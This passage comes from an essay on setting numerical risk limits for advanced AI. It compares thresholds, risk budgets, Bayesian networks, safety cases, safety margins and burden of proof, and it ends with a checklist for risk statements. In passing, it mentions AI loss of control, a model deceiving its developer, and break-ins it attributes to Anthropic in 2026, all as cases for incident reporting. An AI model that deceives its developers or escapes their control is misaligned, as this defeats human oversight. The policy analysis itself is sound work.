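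A severity threshold counts every accident above it equally, so ten that each kill 100 people count ten times as much as one that kills 1,000. A catastrophe-weighted definition instead gives one large accident more weight than several smaller ones with the same total deaths. If the analyst raises deaths to the power 1.2, the larger disaster in the table outweighs the smaller by about 25,000 to 1, compared with 1,000 to 1 for expected deaths.

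Changing the threshold doesn't solve the problem. A threshold of a million deaths excludes the smaller disaster and leaves only the larger one, but it counts a disaster that kills two million people the same as human extinction. New York's change from 100 deaths to "more than 50" extended the law to more incidents, but it also made the total depend more on the smallest of them.

Lawmakers could set several death-toll thresholds, with a lower permitted probability at each higher threshold, as FN limit lines do. Suppose they allowed a 1-in-50 chance of more than 50 deaths and a 1-in-10-million chance of more than a million. The system in the example would meet the first limit but exceed the second, which covers the outcomes that make it dangerous.

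The California and New York laws use the threshold to decide which dangers a developer must assess and report, not to rank them. A developer can comply with both laws and still give most of its attention to the scenario with a billion deaths. It would be a mistake to treat the probability of crossing the threshold as the size of the risk.

Gasiola and colleagues warn that multiplying probability by severity has a "blind spot", because a very severe but improbable harm may come out as a minimal risk. In this example, however, the improbable disaster accounts for almost the whole expected loss. The blind spot appears when severity is rated on a scale with a maximum score. Many organisations score probability and severity on short scales and plot them on a grid. Touzet and colleagues give the British government's National Risk Register as an example of such scoring. On a five-point scale, 100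 deaths might score 4 for severity and anything above 1,000 might score 5, with a 1-in-100 chance scoring 3 for probability and a one-in-a-million chance scoring 1. The smaller disaster would then get 4 × 3 = 12 and the larger 5 × 1 = 5. This reverses the ranking by expected loss, although both methods multiply probability by severity.

### Proposals for a numerical limit

A more direct rule would state the highest acceptable probability of a given harm. Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung examined such "risk thresholds" in 2024. They considered them better founded than capability thresholds, because they concern the harm that people want to avoid, but much harder to evaluate reliably. They advised companies to set risk thresholds, use them to choose capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. They thought regulators should eventually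 set the risk thresholds.

A hypothetical example shows how a limit on risk could be converted into a threshold on a test score. Suppose a model may raise the yearly chance of a mass poisoning by at most 1 in 10,000. Suppose also that twenty people a year attempt one, and that without AI each has a one-in-a-million chance of succeeding, so the yearly chance is 2 in 100,000. A model that made each attempt six times as likely to succeed would raise this to 12 in 100,000, an increase of 1 in 10,000. The developer would then look for the test score that corresponds to a sixfold improvement and require stronger safeguards for any model that reaches it. The limit is useful only if somebody can estimate the number of attackers, their present chance of success and how much a model with a given test score would raise that chance outside the laboratory.

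Touzet and colleagues describe a version for regulators in which developers would model the risk, independent experts would audit the models, and a regulator would compare the results with a tolerance set in advance before certifying a system for release. They found that nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines all combine probability estimates with fixed requirements that hold whatever the estimates are. They would like the same for AI, but engineers can't yet guarantee much about systems whose inner workings they don't understand. Touzet and colleagues therefore call for research into AI designs that can be proved safe. They leave policymakers to decide what level of risk is tolerable.

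Banerjee and Raju go further towards automation with a "risk budget", a ceiling on expected harm that they divide among a system's data, hardware and models. A hospital with a budget of ten expected injuries a year, for instance, might allot four to the data, one to the hardware and five to the model. They prove that the monitoring software keeps a system within its budget, given certain assumptions. But the proof offers little protection against a danger that has not yet appeared in the system's behavior.

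Jackson and colleagues compare two methods of supplying the numbers. One builds attack scenarios and estimates each step, and the other sets thresholds with a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked events in which each event's probability depends on the events leading to it. A network can represent the links between inputs that most models ignore, and analysts can update it as test results and incidents come in. But it also needs many probabilities. An event with ten possible causes, each either present or absent, has 1,024 combinations, and in the general case somebody has to supply a probability for each one.

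Neither method is standard. Jackson and colleagues point out that the code of practice under the EU AI Act calls for "state of the art" risk modeling without defining the term, and that specialists disagree about what would qualify.

### A limit that nobody can verify

Suppose a government allows each developer a one-in-a-million chance per year of causing human extinction, which is 8,200 expected deaths. A developer submits a careful analysis that arrives at one in ten million, ten times better than the limit. The analysis has a 1% chance of containing a serious flaw, and if it does, the yearly risk is 1 in 1,000. The full probability is then

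(0.0000001 × 0.99) + (0.001 × 0.01) ≈ 0.00001.

That is about 1 in 100,000, ten times the limit, and even a reported risk of zero would barely lower that figure. To meet the limit, the developer would have to show that the chance of a serious flaw in its argument was below about 1 in 1,100. The error rates that Ord and colleagues collected from science and medicine suggest that few arguments are that reliable, and arguments about new AI systems are unlikely to be.

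Experience cannot verify a very low limit on the risk of disaster, because by the rule of three, an upper bound of one in a million a year requires three million years without one. Testing can verify limits for events that happen often, such as conversations. If a model gets through three million realistic conversations without a certain kind of failure, the failure rate is probably below one in a million per conversation. But Touzet and colleagues doubt that behavior in the laboratory reliably predicts behavior elsewhere. And a service with a billion conversations a year could meet that limit and still have 1,000 failures. Gasiola and colleagues warn about this choice of event. The same system can appear safe if the event is "this conversation causes harm" and dangerous if it is "some conversation this year causes harm".

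The government would also have to say which figure the limit applies to. Suppose the limit is 1 in a million per year, and an analyst gives 90% of the weight to a yearly risk of 1 in 10 million and 10% to a risk of 1 in 10,000. Her median estimate, 1 in 10 million, is within the limit, but her mean, about 1 in 100,000, exceeds it. A rule about expected deaths needs the mean. A more cautious regulator might use the upper figure, while a developer would prefer the median. The government would also have to say whether the limit applies to each developer or to all of them together. If ten developers each use up an allowance of 1 in a million, the public faces ten times that risk. FN limit lines have the same grouping problem.

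New reporting rules will improve the evidence only slowly. California requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days and New York within 72 hours, and officials will publish yearly summaries. But a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and a model's deception of its developer counts only if it occurs outside tests designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Anthropic's 2026 break-ins would probably not qualify, because they injured nobody and the company found no attempt to deceive it. Incident records that omit such near misses are a poor source of data on precursors to a disaster.

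None of this shows that the developer's system is dangerous, but nobody can tell a system with a one-in-a-million risk from one with a risk ten or a hundred times higher. A numerical limit therefore can't be used to confirm that a system is safe enough, though it can still rule out a system whose developer's own best estimate is above it. The 2023 survey's median of 5% over a century, which covers permanent disempowerment as well as extinction, comes to about 1 in 2,000 a year for the whole field, some 500 times a limit of one in a million. A government that adopted the limit and believed the survey would have to stop the development of such systems or admit that it did not mean the limit literally.

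### Alternatives to a number

Capability triggers do not require an estimate of probability. A company can test whether a model helps a novice make a toxin before anyone has used it to do so, and outsiders can repeat the test. This is a large advantage for a harm with no record of past frequency. But, as Touzet and colleagues put it, capabilities are sources of risk and not risks themselves. A test of a model's abilities would give the same result whether the model was open to 500 vetted scientists or to 50 million anonymous users. A trigger also does not measure the danger that remains once safeguards are in place. Developers may revise the triggers they have chosen, though California requires them to publish any material change to their framework, with reasons, within 30 days.

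A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. Before a public release, the developer might argue that the model cannot do a certain kind of harm, or that it could but the safeguards would stop it, and attach the tests that support each claim. This suits AI better than a fixed list of requirements because systems differ so much, and it gives critics specific claims to challenge. Touzet and colleagues object that safety cases do not aim to cover every route to harm or to estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. They want risk models to feed into safety cases, not to be replaced by them. Another problem is that the company that wants to release the system usually writes the safety case. An independent reviewer helps with this conflict of interest, but a persuasive argument can still be wrong, and the figures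 for model error apply to safety cases as they do to any other argument.

A safety margin keeps the numerical limit but makes the developer aim well below it. Benjamin and colleagues designed margins for spacecraft and other systems in which the known risks are only part of the total. The rule is

known risk × (1 + margin ratio) ≤ limit.

They suggest a ratio of about 4 for a new technology developed under significant time pressure, where cost or schedule matters at least as much as safety and management tends to be top-down. If the limit is 1 in 10,000, the known risks can then total no more than 1 in 50,000. Under extreme pressure the ratio rises to 9. It drops to zero only after at least 125 uses of the same or an equivalent system, with clear signs that the risk has levelled off. In the rocket programs they studied, the total risk halved about every 40 flights because engineers fixed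 each hidden fault after it appeared.

The ratios are based on real failures, unlike most proposals for AI, though most of the data come from spaceflight. Benjamin and colleagues favour multiplying over adding a fixed amount because good precautions, unlike narrow fixes, often reduce unknown risks along with known ones. After *Columbia*, NASA began inspecting Shuttles in orbit for foam damage, and the same inspections could reveal damage from tiny meteoroids.

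Multiplication is the wrong way to correct very small probabilities, though. If a developer calculates a 1 in a billion risk of extinction, a ratio of 9 raises it only to 1 in 100 million. The flawed-analysis calculation above would raise it to about 1 in 100,000, which is a thousand times higher. A margin allows for faults missing from a mostly sound list, but it cannot correct an analysis that is fundamentally wrong. Using a margin also assumes that a product stays the same long enough for its faults to emerge, but AI developers may replace a model before users have found its faults.

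The remaining approach is to decide who loses when the evidence is inadequate. If the burden of proof is on the developer, a system stays off the market until the developer has shown that it is safe enough. The developer knows the system best, profits from it, and can pay for the tests, while the people at risk mostly have no say. The rule also gives the developer a reason to investigate, because missing data count against the developer. Gasiola and colleagues describe the opposite incentive, which they call "risk hacking", where a company picks whichever interpretation of risk suits it. For instance, a company could treat any harm it has never observed as having a probability of zero, and then collect as little data as possible.

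What a developer must prove then matters more than who must prove it. Nobody can show that an advanced AI system has less than a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction, so requiring that proof would amount to a ban, and it would face the old objection to precautionary principles that bans have dangers too. A government that wants a ban should argue for one openly. A regulator could reasonably require a developer to prove something narrower, such as that its safeguards stop a listed set of attacks when independent testers try them, or that staff can shut the system down within a minute. Failing such a test would be informative, but a system could pass and still be vulnerable to attacks that nobody had listed, so the regulator would still have to judge the risk from those.

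A government could combine these approaches by setting a numerical limit as a goal, deriving capability triggers from it, asking for a safety case when a model reaches a trigger, and applying a margin to the risks that analysts can model. Decisions about cyberattacks and other harms with some history would rely heavily on the numbers. For extinction, the numbers would mostly show how far the evidence is from establishing that the goal has been met.

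### A checklist for risk statements

Much of the confusion about limits comes from incomplete statements of risk. "The risk of catastrophe is low" could mean a one-in-ten chance of a blackout this century or a one-in-a-million chance of extinction this year. The table lists what a complete statement should include. The right-hand column is an invented statement about one AI system.

| Item | Question to answer | Example |
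|---|---|---|
| Event | What exactly would happen, and what would cause it? | A single cyberattack that uses the system and kills more than 1,000 people |
| Period | Over what time? | The calendar year 2027 |
| Measure | Is the figure a probability, an expected loss or a weighted loss? | A probability of 1 in 500; with an average toll of 5,000, ten expected deaths |
| Source of the probability | Did it come from counting, a model or judgment? | Records of past attacks, plus twelve experts' estimates of how much the system would help at each step |
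| Allowance for error | What if the list of scenarios is incomplete or the reasoning is wrong? | A margin ratio of 4 for unlisted attacks, which raises the probability to 1 in 100 and the expected deaths to 50; no allowance for a flaw in the model as a whole |
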